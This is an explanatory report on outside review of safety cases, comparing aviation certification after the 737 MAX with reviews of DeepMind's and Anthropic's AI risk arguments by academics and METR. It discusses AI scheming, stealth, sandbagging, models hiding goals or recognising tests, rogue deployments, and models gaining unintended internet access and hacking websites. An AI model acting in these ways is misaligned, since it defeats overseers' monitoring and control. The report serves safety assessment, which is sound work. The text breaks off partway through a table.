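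Congress tried to give future reviewers some of the same advantage with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. The FAA must also check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings about a critical design feature. If these rules had applied to the 737 MAX, Boeing would have had to explain what MCAS could do, and the FAA itself would have had to examine the four-second assumption. These rules help less with hazards that don't involve automatic controls or pilots.

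The act also created a panel of experts to examine Boeing's safety culture and its delegated unit. In February 2024, the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit, which reduced managers' opportunities to interfere. It warned that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members, for example when deciding pay or whom to lay off first. Even without pressure from managers, members may hesitate to raise problems because their salaries depend on Boeing.

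The FAA has kept the system of delegation. In 2025, it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years, until 2028. That September, it also let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the FAA. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly, so sharing this work does not affect who reviews a new system like MCAS. Because delegation continues, the reforms rely on making delegated reviewers freer to object and on more FAA involvement, rather than on replacing those reviewers with outsiders.

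### How much of the record review can claim

Bloomfield and Rushby write that the safety record of commercial aircraft justifies the way regulators certify them. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in 2019, the world's airlines had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. The review's chair gave certification a major share of the credit. But the same report calls the record a direct result of "human capabilities", which covers everyone from designers to maintenance crews. No comparable fleet has flown without certification, so nobody can measure how much certification contributes.

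Conservative design deserves some of the credit. If MCAS had compared two sensors or kept its original limit on how far it could move the stabiliser, a faulty reading would have been much less dangerous, even if no reviewer had foreseen it. Designers who follow the rule against single failures protect passengers from some mistakes that nobody anticipates. Reviewers can help by insisting on the rule, so the benefits of good design and review are hard to separate.

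Airliners also operate in a fairly predictable environment. They fly between known airports under air traffic control, and each new model resembles the last. This makes old evidence useful, but it can make reviewers too trusting. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because the tanker already had it, but the 737 MAX version worked quite differently.

Pilots sometimes save an aircraft from a fault that review missed. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same malfunction with a different crew. A third pilot who happened to be on the flight deck recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. That flight would count as a success if only catastrophes were treated as failures, even though the design had failed.

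The flight should also have been a warning. The captain reported several of the alerts in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had cut the power to the stabiliser, so the next crew did not know about the action that had saved the aircraft.

Rushby's account depends heavily on this kind of learning. In commercial aviation, he writes, people report incidents promptly, investigate them dispassionately and correct the faults, and the FAA can ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 787 in 2013 after battery problems. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA took nine days to issue an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond to a runaway stabiliser. The directive did not mention MCAS, and the fleet kept flying until after the second crash. Bishop's model may be right about long-term safety, but people who fly between the discovery of a fault and its repair are still exposed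 to it.

The safety record best supports the checks that DO-178C describes in detail, which compare software with its requirements. Even for these checks, it does not separate the contribution of independent reviewers from that of careful programmers and testers. It is much weaker evidence on whether reviewers can find unsafe requirements or false assumptions. To measure the reviewers' contribution, regulators would need to record how many serious faults each group finds before an aircraft enters service, and how many turn up later without causing a crash.

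## Outside review of AI companies' safety cases

An aircraft manufacturer needs a regulator's approval before its aircraft can carry passengers, but an AI developer usually decides for itself when to release a model. The developer is therefore both the author of the safety case and the deciding authority. Outsiders have begun to review some of these cases. Detailed reviews now exist for Google DeepMind, which had little contact with its reviewers, and Anthropic, which gave its reviewers confidential documents.

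### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues examine DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

*To cause severe harm, a scheming model needs both the stealth of a highly skilled human and some situational awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.*

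Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests. The argument does not require DeepMind to prove that the model's aims are good, and it requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities. The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning explicitly and for publishing the tests.

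Each of the six reviewers first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked the scope and logic of the argument, drew up its own model of the system, and worked out four ways an AI model used inside Google could contribute to severe harm. After that, it weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases.

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the case, but elsewhere had described it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide which harms qualify. The team defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

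Other terms were also unclear. DeepMind said the case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It did not specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, which can make a model much more capable. Nor did it say how long the case would remain valid, which matters because DeepMind has a commercial reason to develop situational awareness. That ability makes a product more useful, but its absence is part of what makes the model safe. The team wanted DeepMind to state what behaviour would show that the case no longer held.

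### Two accidents and four claims

The team's most effective objection was to the first premise. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both accidents, one bad change got through ordinary controls without any stealth and reached a system where it could do enormous damage.

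Knight Capital's loss is less than half the team's own minimum for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike is a true counter-example. The CrowdStrike update contradicts DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which DeepMind had used to support its premise. DeepMind could reply that its case concerns deliberate harm and that both incidents were accidents. But if an honest mistake can get through ordinary controls, a deliberate act might too, without exceptional stealth. To repair the argument, DeepMind would have to show that Google's own controls are better, and the team found that the case hardly describes them.

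The team also found little support for the first premise in the evidence DeepMind cited. The research showed at most that situational awareness is a matter of degree and relevant to safety, not that a model needs it to cause severe harm. For the claim about human oversight, DeepMind had promised "threat modelling and examples" but supplied only a short paragraph comparing AI models with employees.

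The tests gave better support to the second premise, but only for narrow versions of it.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from DeepMind's tests |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks that level of stealth in real use | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that DeepMind tested | Moderate |
| It lacks basic situational awareness in real use | Weak |

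DeepMind had a measured claim about performance on certain tasks, but the safety argument depends on a useful claim about what the model can do when Google's staff use it. The team gave its ratings in words because the likelihoods needed for a confirmation measure would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. A precise score also would not have settled the main dispute, which was about whether the tests measured the right abilities and applied to real use.

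### The three counter-cases

In its first counter-case, the team argued that DeepMind's tests could not establish that the model lacked dangerous abilities. It said the tests were narrow and overlapped, and that DeepMind had not proved that the model was not sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. No set of tests could rule out sandbagging completely, so the team could more reasonably have asked for evidence that it was unlikely. But the team's broader point stands, because a model that fails a test may have been unable to pass it or may not have tried.

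The second counter-case is about human oversight. DeepMind compared its model to an employee, but AI models work faster than employees, can all make the same mistake at once, and may produce more than people can check. People who check a lot of automated work also get tired and start to trust it.

The team's third objection was that product tests are never enough for a system that could cause severe harm. Reviewers in aviation, nuclear power and medicine also examine the organisation that built the system and how it did the work. This objection would apply to almost any safety case that relies on testing an AI model, so it is less specific to DeepMind's. It does point to evidence that a developer could collect, such as records of who checked the tests.

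### What the reviewers could not know

The team judged DeepMind's case by the rules of Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield helped devise and that DeepMind had not claimed to follow. Some of the faults the team found are therefore only departures from those rules. For example, the team listed DeepMind's either/or argument as a fault of form, although the argument is logically valid.

DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review began and was able to comment on a draft near the end. The paper's main text does not report a reply to the findings. The team writes that with more contact, it might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. Instead, it had to write its own definitions, hazard analysis and system description. Some of what it reported as missing may exist inside DeepMind.

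A larger uncertainty is whether DeepMind relied on the case when it released the model. The team applied the standards it thought suitable for a deployment decision. The absence of hazard records is serious if the case supported that decision, but if DeepMind wrote the case only as research, the absence is unsurprising and reveals little about how it decided. The CrowdStrike objection is sound either way because it concerns the case's argument.

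### METR's first two reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had much more contact with Anthropic, the developer it reviews. Anthropic calls its documents risk reports, but they are structured like safety cases, with a top claim about risk backed by supporting claims and evidence.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report and an internal review of it, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. To check for misrepresentation, METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had completed only one such interview by publication, which revealed no substantial inconsistency.

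The list of assumptions led to the most important correction. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to look for bad intentions, but this works less well if training has put pressure on what that reasoning says. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not have found this by reading the argument, because the error was in what Anthropic believed about its own training.

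An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic was overconfident that it would notice signs of bad intentions in the model, especially if the model could recognise a test. METR considered the redactions justified. Only two withheld items mattered to its assessment: estimates of the increase in effective computing power that went into Opus 4, which METR could not verify directly, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed.

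In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* reached a similar conclusion about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". However, METR was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR knew the tests had missed some less serious misbehaviour, so it suspected they had missed more.

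During this review, Anthropic told METR privately that one set of experiments measuring a dangerous ability had methodological problems, and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR removed two significant issues and several minor ones from the review. METR also read the five passages Anthropic had redacted from the public version. METR thought publishing them would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside.

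### A survey of 16 employees

METR's next review, published in May 2026, was its most critical. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the risk that an AI model could do research by itself, which might speed up the development of weapons or more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe in this way was very low.

Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools. Anthropic followed up with the five employees whose answers implied a higher risk.

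| Answer | At first | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (less than a 50 per cent chance) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which covered everything from 0 to 50 per cent. The results would have looked the same whether all 15 people thought the chance was 40 per cent or 1 per cent. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the risk is "very low", even if everybody answered honestly.

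METR also thought the survey's design might have encouraged reassuring answers. The title and introduction told employees that the survey would help decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and the main question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". Following up only with people who gave worrying answers could have pressured them to change their minds. METR had no particular reason to think this had happened, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations.

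Anthropic reported that none of the five survey participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR had discussed the survey in its March review and accepted that all five had changed their answers. It discovered the error only when it examined the survey again and corresponded with Anthropic.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. Anthropic inferred that the risk was low because the model could not fully replace its researchers. METR pointed out that research could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. This objection is an undercutting defeater because it challenges Anthropic's inference from the survey result rather than the result itself.

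METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible claims, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research.

METR updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. The main change was to clarify that one respondent had not directly answered. This correction made Anthropic's report more accurate but did not make its argument much stronger. METR removed the significant issue that the correction addressed, along with one minor issue, but kept its verdict that the evidence was inadequate.

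METR's ratings need careful reading because it calls an issue "critical" only if the issue is likely to make METR disagree with the report's main conclusion. It found no critical issues in this review because it had other evidence for the conclusion. Without that evidence, METR says, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have rated some issues as critical. A manager who checked only for critical issues would miss the finding that the case had failed to prove its claim. Some of the other evidence came from months of public use, so it was unavailable when Anthropic decided to release the model.

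### The August 2026 risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the estimate because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also asked one of its own models, Mythos 5, to review its risk report, and gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code. Such a review may find errors, but it is not independent, because Anthropic built the reviewer.

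The blogger thezvi, an outsider with no special access, raised a strong objection in *Anthropic Risk Report* to Anthropic's confidence that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. During one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic did not notice until it searched its old records after similar events at OpenAI.

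METR reviewed two sections of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight, because they based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic shared extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. It was therefore questioning one of Anthropic's conclusions, whereas in the May review it had accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the evidence.

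On 15 October, shortly before METR published the first of these reviews, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Jurkovic and colleagues, who had taken on their review before the announcement, did not have this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

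The terms of METR's five reviews have varied.

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The full report, an internal review, answers to a list of assumptions, and one employee interview | Checked the text first but changed nothing |
| March 2026 | The full report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Could veto or redact; METR reworded one minor issue |
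| May 2026 | The public report and some internal documents, including the survey questions | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| October 2026 | Only the internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| November 2026 | The private report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information |

Reviewers with greater access can base their conclusions on evidence that readers cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside METR's November review, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell that evidence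 is missing but have to trust METR about what it showed.

### A separate assessment of four companies

METR has also made its own assessment of the risk, rather than starting from a developer's argument. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR then assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

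METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made those deployments very hard to stop. In March, METR had agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low. These findings are compatible, because a small rogue deployment need not lead to a catastrophe. But a company deciding how closely to monitor its agents would learn more from the separate assessment of rogue deployments, because METR chose to examine what could happen before a catastrophe.

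The companies had no right to approve the published report, although they could redact their own confidential information. They could also withdraw silently at any point before agreeing to let METR use that information. This could introduce survivorship bias, because readers would not have known if a company with alarming results had withdrawn.

METR acknowledges that the exercise was not designed to hold companies robustly to account, and that its need for good working relationships affected some of its decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, was also anxious to stay on good terms with its customer. Unlike QinetiQ, METR examined the evidence and told readers about the pressure.

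### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must obtain an outside review only if the report meets two conditions:

- **It covers a highly capable model.** Anthropic must have concluded that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that progress in AI has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.
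- **It is significantly redacted.** The redactions must be so important that someone reading the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that this is so.

The trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can also request a review of any risk report. It has had this power since April 2026, according to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026). thezvi noted with disapproval that the trust had not requested a review of the August report.

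The first condition makes this requirement weak, because if Anthropic concludes that its models fall below the threshold, it does not have to commission a review, however much it redacts. A developer may be biased about whether its own model has crossed a threshold, and METR's November review shows that an outsider can judge this differently. METR's reviews of earlier models went beyond this minimum.

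Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but it has to consult its board and get the trust's approval. Reviewers must be experts in testing for dangerous abilities and have reasons to be candid. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. Anthropic gives them the whole report, except for anything it has to withhold for legal reasons, but it may divide the sections among several reviewers.

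The reviewers then publish their views on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They must not reveal confidential information but can otherwise write what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. These terms are better than those of METR's reviews up to October 2026, most of which Anthropic could have vetoed.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's policy excludes the closest relationships but not friendships or shared offices, so it does not fully answer this criticism. Gyges is also right about authority, since METR depends on Anthropic for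 access. But a reviewer without authority can still find errors, as METR did with the survey, and publish them for others to act on.

The timetable is another weakness. Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decisions on the report and any release plans, and normally tell the board afterwards. The reviewers may therefore receive the report after the decision it is meant to inform. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust begin theirs.

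Anthropic can also change these rules with its board's approval, and it issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. About once a year, it must commission an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Like the military audits that Haddon-Cave criticised, this check covers only process, not whether the company's conclusions about risk were right.

### Pledges and law

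Anthropic says that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made a more general pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. How much that pledge means depends on who chooses the evaluators, what they see and whether they can publish criticism. Anthropic's policy at least specifies these things for the reviews it requires.

Illinois has gone further by making outside scrutiny a legal duty. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the state's new law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A covered developer will not be able to avoid an audit by deciding that its models are below a threshold. An annual audit can still come too late for a particular release. Its value will also depend on whether auditors test the safety argument or only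 check that the company followed its own procedures.

### Effects on release decisions

There is no clear example so far of a company delaying or cancelling a release because of one of these reviews, and most came too late to have that effect. DeepMind published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues finished their paper in April 2026. People were already using Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 when METR reviewed Anthropic's case for them. Anthropic announced its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, and METR began its official review the next day. The model had been public for weeks when METR published its review, and METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion without the experience of those weeks.

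The nearest thing to a counter-example is Anthropic's Model 2. In August 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic did not plan to release the model, although it appeared to be more powerful than the company's best public models. But Anthropic announced the plan before METR published either review of the August report, and thezvi suggests that the model may be either too dangerous to release or just specialised for the company's own work.

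The reviews have had more effect on what Anthropic writes and perhaps on how it trains later models. METR's questions in 2025 led Anthropic to correct its account of the pressure on its models' written reasoning. METR also recommended avoiding unnecessary pressure of this kind and called it promising that Anthropic had suggested steps toward this for future models. A review that comes too late for one model can therefore still make the next one easier to check. To affect a release directly, reviewers would need to see the case before the company decides, and the company would need to explain how it had answered their objections.

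## How review copes with larger cases and faster releases

Reviewers can influence a release only if they finish before it. Finishing in time is harder when a case contains more claims, the developer writes more cases or allows less time for each, or the system is harder to understand. Hiring more reviewers helps with a growing number of cases, but it does little good if nobody understands the system.

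According to *LLMs as Judges*, the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. If reviewers look for ways that one claim affects another, their work grows faster than the number of claims. A case with 100 claims has 4,950 pairs of claims, and a case with 500 has 124,750. Nobody checks every pair, but a reader can see some flaws only by comparing two claims from distant parts of the case.

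### How much time reviewers need

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives the clearest published figure for the effort a review takes. The six reviewers spent about four person-months on one round of criticism, with no second round to examine DeepMind's answers.

Suppose a developer releases six models a year, writes four cases for each, and gets one such round of review for every case. The reviewers then need

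6 × 4 × 4 = 96 person-months a year,

which is the work of eight people full time. A large AI company could easily afford that, but the annual total hides the deadline. Each release needs 16 person-months of review, so eight people take two months and finish just as the next release arrives. To finish in two weeks, the developer would need about 32 reviewers, who would then have nothing to do for the next six weeks. A second round of the same length would double all these figures.

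The estimate of four person-months may be too high for routine work, because some of the team had never worked on a safety case and the team had to write definitions and a hazard analysis that a developer could have supplied. The estimate may also be too low, because the team reviewed a short public document and had no confidential evidence to read.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how long the process takes. METR received a draft of the first risk report on 20 August 2025 and published its review ten weeks later, on 28 October. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR received the draft on 11 February 2026, sent its first comments two weeks later, and had a final text by 4 March. A three-week review could fit into many release schedules if the developer handed over the draft early enough.

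But haste can leave disagreements unresolved. In the post announcing *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's team wrote that more time and discussion could have resolved some of its disagreements with reviewers. It published anyway because it considered the subject timely. Reviews can also lag behind new models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model that Anthropic had already given to selected organisations.

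Comparable figures for aviation and nuclear licensing are scarce. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), from the US government nuclear laboratory INL, describes the nuclear industry's traditional safety documentation as static, time-consuming and poorly integrated across engineering disciplines.

Developers also have to maintain old cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that a safety case should last from the start of development until the system is retired. If each model in the example stays in service for two years, the developer has 48 cases to keep up to date across 12 models.

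The easiest way to save time is to send back incomplete cases. DeepMind's reviewers might have done this if they had been in closer contact with the company. A reviewer could check in a day or so whether a case defines its top claim, system, surroundings and period of validity, and could refuse to go further until it does.

### Checking a case in pieces

Rushby's insistence on deductive steps makes it easier to divide the review. If the subclaims in a step guarantee the claim above them, a reviewer can check that step without reading the rest of the case. Ten people can check ten branches at the same time. When the developer changes one branch, reviewers need to recheck only the steps that depend on it.

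Bloomfield and Rushby simplify the job further by allowing only five kinds of step, such as splitting a claim into parts or replacing a vague claim with a precise one. They keep long calculations and proofs out of the argument and cite the results as evidence. A large branch can also become a separate case, and the main case then uses its top claim like a lemma in a mathematical proof.

Someone still has to judge the argument as a whole. Suppose one branch uses "the model" for an AI model alone, and another uses it for the same model with internet access and long-term memory. Every step may look correct to the person checking it, but the conclusion does not follow. DeepMind's reviewers reduced this risk by assigning a different person to each of the argument's two branches, then having them criticise each other's work. With 20 branches, each reviewer would have to criticise the work of 19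 others. A chief reviewer who reads only summaries could miss a connection, as FAA staff did when they received information about MCAS in scattered documents.

### Reusing arguments and reviews

Reviewers can also avoid checking the same argument twice. Bloomfield and Rushby call a standard argument that experts have already checked a "theory". In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), they write that standards bodies "should deliver theories not guidelines".

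If standard arguments make up half the work in the staffing example, and confirming that they apply takes a fifth as long as reviewing them from scratch, each case takes 2.4 person-months rather than four. The developer then needs about five reviewers instead of eight.

The drawback is that an error in a theory affects every case that uses it. Suppose a developer writes a separate argument on the same point for each of 24 cases, and each argument has a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw. One or two are probably flawed, but almost certainly not all 24. A carefully checked theory might have only a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, which is better on average, but if it is flawed, all 24 cases fail together. The four-second response time that Boeing took from FAA guidance was a shared assumption of this kind.

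AI developers have little to reuse so far. DeepMind's case cited no outside theories, so its reviewers had none to check. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the field as lacking a coherent, reusable structure and offers templates to provide one. A template structures an argument and may remind the developer of a missing claim, but the developer still has to find the evidence.

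A developer can also ask for one review to cover several models. Anthropic argued that its conclusions about Opus 4.6 would hold for later models within a stated scope, and METR mostly agreed. But METR also wanted the conclusions to stop applying if another major AI developer used a Claude model on a large scale, since that developer's safeguards might be weaker.

METR was more doubtful when Anthropic reused evidence from an earlier model. Anthropic had reasoned that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar enough to Opus 4.5. METR had confidential information about how the training had changed, and had measured Opus 4.6's abilities itself. It thought the differences might well be too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

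### Matching effort to risk

In the staffing example, every case gets the same attention. If only one of the four cases for each release concerns a severe risk, and the other three take one person-month each, the total falls from 96 person-months to 42. Most of that reduction has to come from accepting less evidence, because Rushby does not let developers of less critical systems leave out subclaims.

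In aviation and the car industry, standards specify how much rigour each level of risk requires. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that no such standard exists for the most advanced AI, so developers must decide themselves how much rigour is enough. Matching effort to risk also does not reduce the work on the most dangerous systems, because they need the greatest effort.

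The same paper proposes ranking defeaters so that a developer investigates the most important ones first. The ranking depends on how much the defeater could reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it threatens the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be true, and how much work it would take to resolve. The table shows a simplified version with invented figures. This version leaves out the threat to the argument's logic and divides the expected loss of confidence by the days of work.

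| Doubt | Chance it is true | Loss of confidence if true | Days to investigate | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some test records are incomplete | 50% | 2 points | 1 | 1.0 |
| The tests left out a common use | 30% | 20 points | 10 | 0.6 |
| The model recognised the tests and behaved well on purpose | 5% | 60 points | 15 | 0.2 |

A team with 11 days would investigate the incomplete records and the missing use, but would not reach the doubt that could do the most damage. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, that unresolved doubt leaves the top claim unsupported. Ranking is a sensible way to decide what to do first, but a reviewer who runs out of time should publish a list of the unexamined doubts.

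Delegation is another way to get through more work, but the FAA's reliance on Boeing's own employees shows that it can make review less independent. METR favours having outsiders assess each company at regular intervals instead of reviewing every release. Its *Frontier Risk Report* recommends this for the whole industry, at least for the risks from AI that companies use internally. Two assessments a year would be much easier to staff than 24 reviews, but a company that released a model every two months would release two or three between assessments.

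### Software that checks structure and consistency

Software can already do some of the dullest review work. Bloomfield and Rushby developed a tool called Clarissa/ASCE with colleagues at the engineering company Honeywell and the University of Texas at Dallas. It checks that all the parts of an argument connect, that the argument has a single top claim, and that every branch ends in evidence, a declared assumption or an accepted doubt. It would find the unsupported claim about the safety cage in the factory press example. The check takes almost no time even on a huge case, but it doesn't cover what the claims mean.

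Researchers have also tried to check some of the meaning. In a method that Bloomfield and Rushby mention, a language model translates each claim into a network of facts with standard terms. A second program then looks for contradictions using answer set programming, which finds which combinations of statements can be true together under given rules. If one branch of the infusion pump's case assumed that only nurses would operate the pump and another assumed that patients would, the program could find the conflict even if the claims were 300 pages apart.

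This is a promising answer to the problem of 124,750 pairs, because a computer can check them all without fatigue. The weak point is the translation, since if the language model misreads a claim, the logic program will check the wrong one. Two branches can also agree and both be wrong about the pump.

### Language models that raise doubts

Language models can produce a long list of possible defeaters in seconds. The question is how many of them are worth a reviewer's time.

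Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, studied about 170 defeaters that an earlier team had obtained from a language model. The defeaters concerned two industrial cases, a 317-element case for a car's adaptive cruise control and a 506-element case for CERN's collider. Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on whether it clearly stated what was wrong, where in the case the problem lay, and why it mattered.

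The experts gave many high scores. For the cruise control, one expert gave full marks to the explanation of why the problem mattered for 55 of the 75 defeaters, and the other did so for 50. But they often chose different defeaters. They gave the same score 56 per cent of the time, when chance alone would have produced 57 per cent. Researchers usually report such results as Cohen's kappa, which is

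κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was −0.02, and it never rose above 0.44 across both cases and all three questions. It was low partly because both experts gave mostly high scores, which raises the agreement expected by chance and leaves little room to exceed it. Even so, the experts' scores are a poor guide to which defeaters a developer should answer first.

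Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the scoring. It learned mainly from defeaters on which the experts had agreed, and used clues such as how closely a defeater's wording matched the claim it attacked. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.84 out of 1. Because the program learned mainly from agreed examples, it may do worse on disputed ones, where reviewers most need help. The scores it gives defeaters measure whether a doubt is clearly expressed, so a false doubt can get full marks if it is clear and well aimed.

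Checking false doubts takes a lot of time. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes what happened when people began sending flaws that AI had supposedly found to the volunteers who maintain widely used software. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, closed their reward scheme after the share of reports they could confirm fell below 5 per cent. At that rate, a maintainer who spends half an hour on each report needs at least ten hours to find one real flaw. The developer of an assurance case would be in a worse position, because they must examine every defeater.

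Asking more models to check the doubts may not help. In one example from *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 AI agents, including some explicitly told to find fault, unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a particular security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) suggests a better division of labour. It compares three ways of using the language model GPT-5.5 to dismiss false alarms, tested on 200 warnings about possible bugs, of which 160 were false and 40 were real. With BugLens and Codex, the model made the final decision. With Evident, the paper's own system, the model could only write a small test program for each warning, and a conventional analysis tool then had to show that the bug could not occur.

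| System | False alarms dismissed, out of 160 | Real bugs dismissed, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
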